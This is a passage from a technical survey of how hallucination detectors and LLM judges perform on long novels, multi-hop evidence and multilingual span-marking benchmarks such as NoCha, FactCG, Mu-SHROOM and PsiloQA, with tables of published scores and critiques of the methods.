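| Model and training data | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
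|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, model-written summaries only | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-8B, all | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-32B, all | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all | 0.715 | 0.542 | 0.210 | 0.310 |

At 100,000 tokens, about three times the longest training length, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its improvement. It caught 54% of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged one of the 50 faithful ones. Llama was already close to chance at 32,000 tokens, a length it had trained on, so texts longer than those in training don't fully explain its poor performance.

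The researchers attribute most of the gain to the injected errors, because training on model-written summaries alone helped much less, but that training set also had only about a third as many examples. The models may also have learned to recognise the injected errors, since the same eight prompts produced them in both the training and test sets. Both Qwen models gained least from the injected examples at 100,000 tokens, where injected errors make up the smallest share of the hallucinated summaries (40%). Separate test scores for natural and injected errors would settle whether the models learned to recognise the injected ones.

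### Other ways to use a judge

Asking judges to reason step by step raised Claude's score at 100,000 tokens from 0.670 to 0.750 but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.670 to 0.610. GPT-5.2's score changed by at most 0.03 at any length. Most of these changes could be due to chance.

The position of the summary in the prompt sometimes mattered more. Moving it from after the novel to before it lowered Claude's score at 64,000 tokens from 0.680 to 0.400. GPT-5.2's score fell by only 0.03, and Qwen3-8B's rose by 0.08. Differences between judges tested with a single prompt may therefore partly reflect how well that prompt suits each judge.

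The retrieval method splits the summary into short pieces and matches each piece to a window of the novel. The windows can only move forward, which assumes the summary follows the order of the book. If a piece fails against its window, the judge checks it against the full text. The summary fails if any piece fails both checks.

| Judge and method | Balanced accuracy, 64,000 | 100,000 | Faithful summaries rejected, 64,000 | 100,000 |
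|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, full text | 0.810 | 0.740 | 18% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 0.830 | 0.750 | 20% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-v3, full text | 0.680 | 0.670 | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-v3, retrieval | 0.510 | 0.500 | 84% | 92% |

The researchers attribute DeepSeek-v3's drop to errors that accumulate over many pieces, as happens whenever a detector splits a response. Missing evidence can't be the main cause, because DeepSeek-v3 had access to the whole novel whenever it rejected a piece. It accepted 98% of faithful summaries when it judged them whole, so it was evidently much stricter with a single sentence than with a long summary. Larger pieces improved its accuracy. GPT-5.2's gain of 0.02 at 64,000 tokens amounts to two more correct verdicts out of 100.

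Retrieval also cut the average input per call to about 37,000 tokens for the 64,000-token texts. But each summary needs several calls, so the total cost may still be higher.

A majority vote of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude helped little. It scored 0.830 at 64,000 tokens and 0.820 at 100,000, while DeepSeek-v4-flash alone scored 0.830 at both.

### Claims about recent novels

Some of LongNovel's English texts are famous. One error injected into a summary of *Sense and Sensibility* replaces Edward Ferrars with his brother Robert. A judge that learned the novel's plot in training could catch this error without using the source, and that knowledge would help as much at 100,000 tokens as at 16,000. Its score may therefore stay stable across lengths even if it gets worse at checking summaries against longer sources.

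*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by using mostly new books. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. The novels are between 49,000 and 336,000 tokens long. Each pair has a true claim and a false claim about the same event, written by people who had read the book. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

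One pair of claims differs on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a key opens. The true claim is that she can't, because the key is really a cure for a poison. To judge the pair, a model has to connect her failed attempts with what the key turns out to be.

GPT-4o did best in the original test, judging 55.8% of pairs correctly. If its errors on the two claims were independent, it would have judged about 75% of single claims correctly, since $0.75^2=0.56$. That is similar to the commercial judges' balanced accuracy on LongNovel. Human readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels on single claims, which would be equivalent to about 95% of pairs, still far above any model.

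In a sample of 121 pairs, 12% required reasoning over only one or two sentences, 40% over a longer passage and 48% over the whole book. Models averaged 59.8% accuracy on the one- or two-sentence pairs and 41.6% on the whole-book pairs. Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the excerpts that best matched each claim. On the claims that all the commercial models could process, GPT-4o labelled 28.9% of pairs correctly with five excerpts, 51.0% with 50 and 58.2% with the full book.

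*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the best score had risen to 67.4%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. That score predates all the strongest judges in LongNovel.

*FABLES* (2024) is closer to LongNovel's task because it evaluates whole summaries of books for faithfulness and omissions. Its annotators had read recent novels on their own, an approach that NoCha adopted. FABLES therefore has human labels for natural errors at around 100,000 tokens, which LongNovel mostly lacks. But it is largely limited to that length, so it can't show how detection changes as texts get longer.

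### From synthetic claims to human ones

Pham and colleagues provide the transfer test that LongNovel's fine-tuned models lack. They wanted training data like NoCha's for less than the $1.70 per claim paid to human writers. When Claude wrote claims directly from a full novel, only 27% were free of problems such as wrong labels and duplicates. They therefore had models compress each of 479 older novels into chapter outlines and a short summary, from which Claude wrote pairs of claims. This raised the error-free share to 83% and lowered the cost to $0.05 per claim.

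They then fine-tuned small models to judge the claims against the full novels, which average 90,000 tokens. The table shows the share of pairs judged correctly for new synthetic claims and for the human-written ones.

| Model | Synthetic claims, before | After | NoCha, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |

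Llama ends up 51 points above chance on the synthetic claims but only 7 points above chance on NoCha. The two tests share a task and an approximate length, but they use different books and their claims were written differently. Pham and colleagues suggest that human-written claims often depend on details that the outlines leave out. LongNovel tested its fine-tuned models only on its own benchmark, so they could lose a similar share of their gains on errors from another source.

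These results also suggest that LongNovel's scores of 0.000 for Llama don't reflect a fixed limit of the model. The same version labelled 27.9% of pairs correctly on books averaging 90,000 tokens, so it must have given some valid verdicts. LongNovel's longer instructions or its settings for extending the context window may have contributed to the zero scores.

### Newer models on long texts

Most tests of newer models measure comprehension, which a judge needs but which doesn't guarantee good verdicts. Kimi K3 leads with 88.7% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a test of reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 scored 100% on questions about fiction at 128,000 tokens. That test has 36 questions, according to Epoch AI, so a model with a true accuracy of about 92% could still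 score 100%.

High scores on simpler long-context tests have been misleading before. GPT-4-Turbo found every planted sentence in one such test at 128,000 tokens, but labelled only 40.2% of NoCha's pairs correctly.

Models do worse on harder comprehension tests. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a novel's plot, its setting and how much time passes in the story. None of them kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

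The test closest to judging is *VELC-Bench* (Dilmegani, July 2026), a commercial benchmark that gave newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, inputs of up to a million tokens and asked them to confirm or reject claims. Checking each claim requires finding one value and comparing it precisely, much like checking LongNovel's numerical errors. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether models can catch errors that involve no single value, such as a summary that reverses a cause and its effect.

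## Multi-hop evidence: support that must be joined, and steps that do not reach the answer

A claim can be hard to check even against a short source if its support is spread over several statements. *Osiris* (Shan, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives an example from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each take two to four steps, or hops, to answer. The question is who the band behind the song "Creeping Death" collaborated with. One passage describes "Creeping Death" as a song by Metallica. Another mentions that the Scorpions worked with the Berlin Philharmonic and that Metallica had a similar collaboration with the San Francisco Symphony.

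Together, the passages support the claim that the band behind "Creeping Death" worked with the San Francisco Symphony. Neither passage is enough alone, because the first doesn't mention an orchestra and the second doesn't mention the song. Suppose a verifier checks one passage at a time and scores the claim 0.2 against the first and 0.4 against the second. *MiniCheck*'s rule for several documents keeps the highest score, 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the verifier rejects a true claim. Taking the highest score over single sentences fails in the same way.

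Splitting the claim instead of the source can cause the opposite error. GPT-4o's wrong answer to this question was the Berlin Philharmonic. A detector might split the resulting claim into "a band recorded 'Creeping Death'" and "a band worked with the Berlin Philharmonic". The passages support both parts, but the first is true of Metallica and the second of the Scorpions. If $R(x)$ means that $x$ recorded the song and $W(x)$ that $x$ worked with the orchestra, the claim is

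$$\exists x\,[R(x)\wedge W(x)],$$

but the detector has only checked

$$\exists x\,R(x)\;\wedge\;\exists y\,W(y).$$

Putting both passages into one input avoids these problems only if the verifier has learned to combine the passages. A correct verdict doesn't prove that it combined them, because a verifier that has already learned who recorded "Creeping Death" could judge both claims correctly from the second passage alone.

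### Counting the hops in real claims

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, measured how often model-written claims need several facts. They used GPT-4o to turn each document into a graph and to find the part of the graph behind each claim:

1. GPT-4o extracts facts from the document as triples, each with two entities and a short description of how they are related.
2. It selects the triples that the claim relies on.
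3. The researchers group triples that share an entity and count the triples in the largest group. This count is the claim's number of hops.

For example, the claim that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality relies on two triples, each linking one of the men to "American". The triples share that entity, so the claim has two hops.

The table compares sentences from RAGTruth's responses with the synthetic claims that *MiniCheck*'s developers made from news articles. It covers only supported claims, because an unsupported claim may have no matching path in the document.

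| Hops | RAGTruth, data-to-text | RAGTruth, summaries | RAGTruth, answers | *MiniCheck*'s news claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 or more | 25.2% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 6.4% |

About half or more of the real claims have at least two hops, compared with 29% of the synthetic ones. However, this count treats each fact as a hop, even when one statement in the source contains several facts. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence that introduces Derrickson as an American director, screenwriter and producer, with his date of birth, produces five triples. The claim that he is an American director would have two hops, even though that one sentence is enough to verify it. Counting this way probably inflates the data-to-text counts most, because every field in the JSON describes the same business.

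The comparison also leaves out the half of *MiniCheck*'s synthetic data designed to need two sentences of support, so the last column probably makes the full training set look simpler than it is.

### Training on multi-hop claims

Lei and colleagues use the same graphs to generate harder training data. They discard graphs that contain loops, extract a chain of three or four connected triples, and have GPT-4o write a short one-sentence claim that mentions every entity in the chain. The original document and this claim form a supported example. To make the unsupported version, GPT-4o removes one of the relations from the document and leaves the claim unchanged.

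In the paper's example of a removal, a document describes a moth species found in India and includes the fact that India is the seventh-largest country by area. GPT-4o deletes that fact. A claim that the moth lives in the world's seventh-largest country would then be unsupported, although the passage about the moth hasn't changed.

This produced 2,068 examples. Another 14,646 came from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, an older set whose questions mostly require two hops. GPT-4o turned each question and its answer into a statement. For HotpotQA, the unsupported examples came from deleting a relation, and for MuSiQue, they came from questions that its builders had made unanswerable.

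The researchers argue that their detector isn't limited by GPT-4o's judgement, because the labels follow from how the examples were constructed. But nobody checked that each deletion removed the support. *MiniCheck* discarded about half of its shortened documents because GPT-4 judged that they still supported the claim, so some of the new labels could be wrong.

FactCG adds these examples to *MiniCheck*'s training data. The next table gives three base models' average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, the pooled benchmark of 11 datasets. "Tuned" means the researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset using its validation examples.

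| Base model | *MiniCheck* data, tuned | With multi-hop data, tuned | *MiniCheck* data, threshold 0.5 | With multi-hop data, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 74.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Flan-T5-large | 75.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

GPT-4o scores 75.9, so the paper's claim that FactCG outperforms it depends on tuning the threshold. A user with no labelled examples from a new domain would have to use a fixed threshold, at which the best FactCG model scores slightly below GPT-4o. At that threshold, the multi-hop data helps only DeBERTa.

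About 30% of DeBERTa's tuned gain comes from the CNN summaries, which contain few unsupported claims. Its score also rose from 76.5 to 80.9 on WiCE, where support often spans several sentences. The WiCE gain is closer to what the method was designed to improve.

When the researchers removed one source of multi-hop data at a time, DeBERTa's average fell by 0.5 points without the document-based examples and by 0.1 without the question-based ones. Removing both lowered it by 3.1 points. Either source alone was therefore nearly as good as both for this model, even though only 2,068 of the 16,714 examples were document-based. The other two base models lost 0.7 to 1.1 points without one source and 1.3 to 1.9 without both. The researchers ran each experiment once, so small differences may be noise.

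These results show that the extra data helps, but not that the extra hops are the reason. A fairer test would add the same number of one-hop claims, made from the same documents in the same way. The paper doesn't report this test, though it does vary the shape of the graphs and finds that chains work slightly better than branching graphs. It also doesn't give detection scores by number of hops.

FactCG also splits long documents into chunks of about 400 to 550 tokens and keeps the highest chunk score, so it can't combine facts from different chunks.

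### Deleting half of the evidence

Lei and colleagues also tested more directly whether verifiers join evidence. They used WiCE, whose annotators listed the smallest sets of sentences that support each claim. They took supported claims for which every set has at least two sentences, then deleted sentences from the document so that each set lost one. A verifier that joins the evidence should accept the claim with the full document and reject it with the shortened one.

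The last column below is the published share of pairs that each verifier judged correctly. The other two columns are calculated from that share and the paper's second measure, which is how often a verifier that accepted a complete document rejected its shortened version.

| Verifier | Accepts the complete document | Accepts both versions | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 76% | 62% | 14% |
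| *MiniCheck*, RoBERTa | 71% | 47% | 24% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 45% | 21% | 24% |
| *MiniCheck*, DeBERTa | 70% | 44% | 27% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 76% | 42% | 34% |
| *MiniCheck*, Flan-T5 | 78% | 49% | 29% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 71% | 39% | 32% |

The best verifier gets 34% of pairs right, compared with 25% from tossing a coin for each document. It accepts 42% of claims both before and after the deletion.

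The researchers present the RoBERTa result as an improvement because FactCG rejected 54% of the shortened documents whose complete version it had accepted, compared with 34% for MiniCheck. But both models judged the same share of pairs (a complete document and its shortened version) correctly. The main difference is that FactCG was stricter, accepting 45% of the complete documents while MiniCheck accepted 71%. With DeBERTa the improvement looks real, since FactCG accepted more complete documents and judged more pairs correctly. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 520 pairs. If that is the correct number, Flan-T5's gain of 3 points could be due to chance.

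Some apparent mistakes may be correct verdicts. If the annotators overlooked a sentence that repeats the deleted fact, the shortened document still supports the claim. Chunking can't explain why verifiers accept shortened documents, because it makes joined evidence harder to find.

### More recall without better detection

Shan and colleagues trained another detector on MuSiQue by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on 39,876 examples with an average context of 2,199 tokens. About half of the examples had a wrong answer that GPT-4o had written to sound plausible. The researchers tested the models on RAGTruth, so their study doesn't show how well the detector works on MuSiQue.

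The first three columns contain published figures. The last two are based on the assumption that the researchers used RAGTruth's full test set, in which 35% of responses contain a hallucination.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.710 | 0.446 | 0.548 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 0.664 | 0.402 | 0.501 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
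| Osiris, the same model after training | 0.938 | 0.366 | 0.527 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Flagging everything | 1.000 | 0.349 | 0.518 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Shan and colleagues emphasise that Osiris has higher recall than GPT-4o and suggest that human reviewers could concentrate on the responses it flags. On these figures, however, Osiris flags 89% of all responses, which would save reviewers little work. Training made the model flag more responses, but it also became slightly worse at telling hallucinated responses from faithful ones.

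The move to RAGTruth also changed the tasks and replaced injected errors with natural ones, so this result doesn't show that multi-hop training is harmful. The threshold may no longer fit the new data, but the study doesn't report AUROC, which would help to test this.

### When every step is supported

A response can also fail after it has found and combined the right evidence. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, which had to decide which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly wrote that Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give* and that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck*. It also correctly concluded that Jewison was born first, but then gave *Please Give* as its answer.

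The study, published in September 2026, separates three dependencies:

- Local soundness ($L$): the source and the earlier steps support every step that makes a claim or an inference.
- Alignment ($A$): the reasoning pursues what the question asks for.
- Closure ($C$): the reasoning, taken as true, establishes the submitted answer.

A response is globally sufficient if both $A$ and $C$ hold. The "local-global gap" contains the responses for which $L=1$ but $A\,C=0$. The *Moonstruck* response is in this gap because it is locally sound and aligned but fails on closure.

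To measure how common the gap is, Chu and colleagues sampled 1,300 questions from the multi-hop datasets HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They kept the 866 whose supplied passages led to a single answer matching the reference, as determined by reviewer agreement or an adjudicator. Three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered each of these questions, giving 2,598 responses.

Two annotators labelled each response. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer, and saw the reference answer only at the end. Another person resolved disagreements, which affected nearly a third of the responses. The two annotators agreed on whether a response belonged in the gap 97% of the time, but much of that agreement comes from the gap being rare. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.756.

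In the final count, 145 responses fell in the gap. They make up 5.6% of all responses, 7.0% of the 2,059 locally sound ones and 46.3% of the 313 globally insufficient ones. The last percentage is large mostly because its denominator is small. Responses with at least one unsupported step were nearly four times as common (539). The gap still matters for accuracy, since it contains 132 of the 484 wrong answers.

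In 69 of the 145 cases, the model's reasoning established the right answer, but the model submitted a different one. In 51, the model reasoned toward the wrong target. In the remaining 25, the reasoning stopped before establishing the right answer.

### How verifiers and the two added judges did

Chu and colleagues tested three verifiers that compare a response with the source. Versions of Ragas and VeriScore, both running on GPT-5.6 Luna, break the response into claims and report the share that the source supports. AlignScore scores each reasoning step against the source and averages the results.

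They then added two judges that are not given the source. The alignment judge, also GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the question and the reasoning and estimates the probability that the reasoning works toward what the question asks for. The closure judge is an entailment model that tests whether the reasoning implies "the answer to the question is" followed by the submitted answer.

The table shows the share of each kind of failure that a detector caught when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of the 1,914 fully reliable responses.

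| Detector | Whole gap | Wrong target | Incomplete reasoning | Different answer submitted | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 11.0% | 9.8% | 20.0% | 8.7% | 40.8% |
| VeriScore | 9.7% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 39.5% |
| AlignScore | 6.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| Alignment judge | 42.1% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 17.4% | 51.8% |
| Closure judge | 42.8% | 13.7% | 64.0% | 56.5% | 13.7% |

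AlignScore's result was almost guaranteed because it scored only the steps, which the annotators had already found to be supported, and not the submitted answer. Ragas and VeriScore did score the answer, but averaging reduces the effect of a single error. If Ragas split the *Moonstruck* response into five correct steps and one wrong answer, the response would score 5/6, or 0.83, even if every claim were judged correctly. Reliable responses averaged only 0.918 because Ragas wrongly marked some of their claims as unsupported. A threshold low enough to accept most of them may also accept the *Moonstruck* response.

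Each added judge was best at catching the failure it was designed for, but missed more than half of the gap. Flagging a response whenever either judge did would catch at least 61% of the gap, since the better judge for each type caught 34, 16 and 39 cases. It would also flag between 5% and 10% of reliable responses.

When the researchers set the thresholds on four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the rest, recall and false alarms barely changed. But the held-out questions came from the same three datasets and three generators, so this doesn't test whether the thresholds transfer to other material.

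The alignment judge also caught more responses with unsupported steps than any verifier that read the source. About a quarter of those responses were also misaligned, which would explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that many unsupported steps wrongly state that the passages contain too little information, and a judge could detect such statements without reading the passages.

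Whether ordinary verifiers should catch these failures depends on what they are for. A grounding detector should catch "*Please Give*" because it contradicts the source when read as an answer to the question. The detector isn't wrong to pass a fully grounded response that answers the wrong question, but the user still needs another check for that, such as *The FACTS Leaderboard*'s rule against dodging the request.

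The gap may become more important as generators improve. Chu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on well-supported reasoning made more responses locally sound but raised the share of responses in the gap from 5.4% to 10.4–10.7%. Their training method, which rewards a model for changing its reasoning when the question changes and its answer when the reasoning changes, kept the share at 6.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol graded these responses and had also helped to construct the training data, so this comparison is less independent than the human-labelled study.

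*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a separate verifier to accept or reject each reasoning step before the generator writes the next. The verifier has a category for reasoning that is valid at every step but misses the right answer. Using it raised average answer accuracy by 8.8 points on the same three benchmarks, while asking generators to check their own steps lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.2%. The verifier was trained on reasoning from these benchmarks, so the gain doesn't show that it would work elsewhere.

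### Scores on HotpotQA

If multi-hop evidence made hallucinations much harder to detect, detectors should do worse on responses to multi-hop questions. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 12 detectors on RAGTruth and on the HotpotQA part of RAGBench. These are the AUROCs of four of them with two of the underlying models:

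| Detector | Qwen2.5 7B: RAGTruth | Qwen2.5 7B: HotpotQA | Llama 2 7B: RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B: HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| Ragas | 0.748 | 0.760 | 0.731 | 0.744 |
| ReDeEP | 0.779 | 0.794 | 0.764 | 0.746 |
| Jia and colleagues' detector | 0.817 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.779 |

Across three underlying models, the score was higher on HotpotQA in 30 of the 36 comparisons, so there is no sign of a consistent drop. In 27 of them it was higher by 0.007 to 0.016, which is oddly uniform for such different detectors, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

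This doesn't mean that the detectors can join evidence, because a multi-hop question often leads to a response made up of single-hop claims. If a model writes that Metallica recorded "Creeping Death" and that Metallica worked with the San Francisco Symphony, a detector can check each claim against one passage. The detector needs both passages only when the response skips the connecting fact. The errors may also be unrelated to the connection, such as an invented date.

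Jia and colleagues' own method fits this explanation. It checks each name, number or noun phrase in the answer against one main stretch of evidence, then uses the results to fine-tune a model. Its training signal has no explicit step for combining two passages, yet it scores highest on HotpotQA with all three underlying models.

The two datasets also differ in that RAGTruth has three tasks and human labels, while the HotpotQA part has one task and labels from GPT-4.

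### Shortcuts and missing links

Lei and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which question-answering models answered multi-hop questions correctly without connecting the facts. Detectors can take shortcuts on such questions too. HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, and the detector that Chundru and Biswas trained on them did almost as well when it wasn't given the passages.

MuSiQue includes unanswerable versions of questions to prevent shortcuts, but its data can still reveal a label in other ways. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, trained a classifier to predict whether retrieved passages contain the fact needed for one step of a MuSiQue question. The task differs from hallucination detection but requires a similar comparison between a text and a needed fact. The classifier's accuracy was 79.4% with the passages and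 63.6% with only the text of the step. Always choosing the more common label would give 50.9%.

A classifier could do this well by using the step's position instead of reading the passages. The passages contained the needed fact for 68.5% of first steps but only 18.5% of fourth steps. A rule that predicts "present" for every first step and "absent" for every later one is 64.9% accurate. The naive rule on RAGTruth is similar, but it uses the task rather than the step's position in the question.

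Multi-hop datasets also contain questions whose supplied passages don't lead to the answer. Kwon and colleagues used a language model to look for a complete path from the evidence to each answer, while Chu and colleagues had people screen the questions.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complete path, automated check | 3.1% | 7.2% | 14.2% |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 16.8% | 7.3% | 57.5% |
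| Supporting passages per question, median | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Words of context, median | 897 | 470 | 1,671 |

The human criteria were stricter, since reviewers also rejected questions that were ambiguous or whose answers didn't match the evidence. But about half of the 434 questions they rejected lacked a necessary fact or a link between facts. Mo and colleagues also found steps where the system had retrieved the passage MuSiQue designates, but the needed fact still seemed to be missing. This happened in 9% to 27% of steps, depending on how they matched passages to steps. The judge was a language model that tended to be too strict.

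A missing link in the evidence can make a detector's training label wrong. One "verified" training example from Shan and colleagues names Álvaro de Mendaña as the discoverer of the country that includes the island of Tepuka. The quoted evidence places Tepuka in Tuvalu and describes Mendaña sailing through "the archipelago" and sighting the island of Nui. It doesn't identify that archipelago as Tuvalu, although text omitted from the quotation may do so. If the link is missing, the example trains a detector to fill the gap from its own knowledge, which is the same mistake as accepting a claim after half of its evidence has been deleted.

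### Separating hops from length

None of these studies varies the number of hops while holding source length constant. The three multi-hop datasets differ in both, and in how much irrelevant text surrounds the evidence, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Qwen3-8B answered about 92% of the screened questions correctly on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 55% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue has fewer supporting passages per question than 2WikiMultiHopQA but more than three times as much text. More hops alone therefore can't explain the difference, but longer contexts, more distracting passages and harder questions all could.

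The deletion test on WiCE keeps the claim fixed and removes only a few sentences from the source. It shows whether a verifier detects a missing piece of evidence, but not whether four pieces of evidence are harder to combine than two.

NoCha, the benchmark of claims about novels, comes closer to the required comparison. Models always had the full novel as the source, and they did much worse on claim pairs that required the whole book than on pairs that one or two sentences could settle. But the whole-book claims may also be vaguer or depend on more inference, and their writers did not match them to the simpler ones.

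The graph method in *FactCG* could provide a better test. Researchers could use it to generate claims with one, two, three and four hops from the same document, keep the claims about equally long, and break one link in each unsupported version. People would need to check that each break removed the support. Researchers would also need to place the facts equally far apart at every hop count, because claims with more hops would otherwise tend to draw on a longer stretch of text.

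## Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA: marking hallucinated spans in many languages

The multi-hop tests all used English text. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, covers 14 languages: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Spanish and Swedish. Detectors have to mark exactly which characters of an answer are hallucinated. The competition was part of SemEval, a series in which research teams test their systems on the same data. According to the organisers' report, *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), 43 teams made 2,618 submissions.

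### How Mu-SHROOM records disagreement

The organisers picked Wikipedia pages by hand, wrote one question about each and collected answers from 38 language models, which didn't see the pages. Several people then marked the parts of each answer that the evidence didn't support.

One English question asks when Chance the Rapper debuted, and the model's answer is "Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011." Each span's soft label is the share of annotators who marked it as hallucinated, which is 0.5455 (six of 11) for "2011" and 0.0909 (one of 11) for "debuted in". The hard labels keep only the characters that more than half of the annotators marked, in this case "2011".

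Intersection over union (IoU), the metric for hard labels, measures the overlap between the characters the detector marked and those the annotators marked. Spearman correlation, the metric for soft labels, compares the order of the detector's scores with the order of the annotators' shares.

The hard label in this example depends on a single vote. If one of the six annotators who marked "2011" had not, a detector that marked it would have an IoU of 0 instead of 1. The soft label would change only from 6/11 to 5/11. The organisers report high disagreement between annotators, so close votes like this could affect many answers.

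The same detector can also score well on one metric and badly on the other. Suppose it gives "2011" a score of 0.4, "debuted in" a score of 0.2 and everything else 0. If the annotators' scores follow the same order, the correlation is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector marks nothing and has an IoU of 0. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example, an English detector with a correlation of 0.422 and an IoU of 0.032.

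### What the leading teams did

The team from the University of California, Santa Cruz, came first in five languages. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes their system, which retrieves text relevant to the question, prompts a language model to identify the hallucinated content, and then finds the matching characters in the answer. The team also searched automatically for a better prompt and combined several systems by treating each one as an annotator.

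Other leading teams imitated the annotators. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), the winning entry in Hindi, had several language models with different roles mark the same answer, using both their own knowledge and outside sources. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) had one model propose spans and three others vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. Voting suits this competition because the soft labels are shares of the annotators' votes.

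Just over half of the submissions (52.6%) used retrieval, and these tended to score higher. Teams that built a retrieval system may also have used stronger models, so retrieval might not explain the whole difference. But it should help, because the annotators judged the answers against evidence that the detectors didn't receive. Without retrieval, a detector has to rely on what its model learned in training. Retrieval may not have been necessary in every language, since Hikal and colleagues mention no retrieval step in their abstract and also came second in German, Swedish and Finnish.

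A highly ranked system could still score far from perfect. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tested methods that included a version of SelfCheckGPT with outside knowledge added. They averaged an IoU of 0.531 and a correlation of 0.567 across the languages.

A later competition in the series asked teams to mark hallucinations by models that process images. According to *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), it covered English, French, Italian and Chinese and attracted 27 teams. At least two teams entered text-only detectors, which can't check an answer against the image and have to rely on clues in its wording.

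### PsiloQA: a larger dataset with automatic labels

Mu-SHROOM has only 1,902 test answers, and its training answers have no labels. In October 2025, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues released PsiloQA in *When Models Lie, We Learn*. PsiloQA covers the same 14 languages and has 63,792 labelled training answers. They built it in four steps.

1. GPT-4o read a random Wikipedia passage and wrote three questions about it (easy, medium and hard), each with a reference answer.
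2. Other language models, 24 in total, answered the questions without the passage.
3. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and marked the words that were inconsistent with them.
4. Automatic filters removed faulty labels, refusals, subjective questions and questions that made no sense without the passage.

One passage in PsiloQA states that the lithographer Lillian Richter lived from 1915 to 2000. A model that had to answer from memory wrote that she was born in 1932. This is a natural error, but the model had no source to misread, so PsiloQA is partly a test of factuality. A detector that receives the passage can check the answer against it, while one without the passage has to judge whether the answer is true.

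The errors may also differ from those in RAG systems. A model given the passage would probably get Richter's birth year right but might add an unsupported detail about her career. PsiloQA's instructions are more lenient towards such additions than RAGTruth's. GPT-4o was told to leave an answer unmarked if its information was irrelevant to the question and didn't contradict the passage.

About four-fifths of the answers contain at least one marked span, and most spans are shorter than five words. The labelling cost about $535. Rykov and colleagues roughly estimate that human labels for RAGTruth's question-answering part, which is less than a tenth the size, cost $3,000.

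The saving brings a risk of labelling errors, because GPT-4o wrote the questions, the reference answers and the labels. If it misreads a passage when writing the reference answer, it may mark a correct response as wrong. Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that its proficiency varies by language, so a detector could score lower in Basque than in English just because the Basque labels are worse. They also warn that relying on one model can introduce bias, a risk that also applies to TRIVIA+'s model-written labels.

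Three annotators marked hallucinated spans in 100 of the English test answers. Their marks had an average IoU of 0.768 with one another, and their combined marks had an IoU of 0.710 with GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. This supports the English labels but doesn't test those in the other 13 languages.

### Uncertainty, prompting and fine-tuning compared

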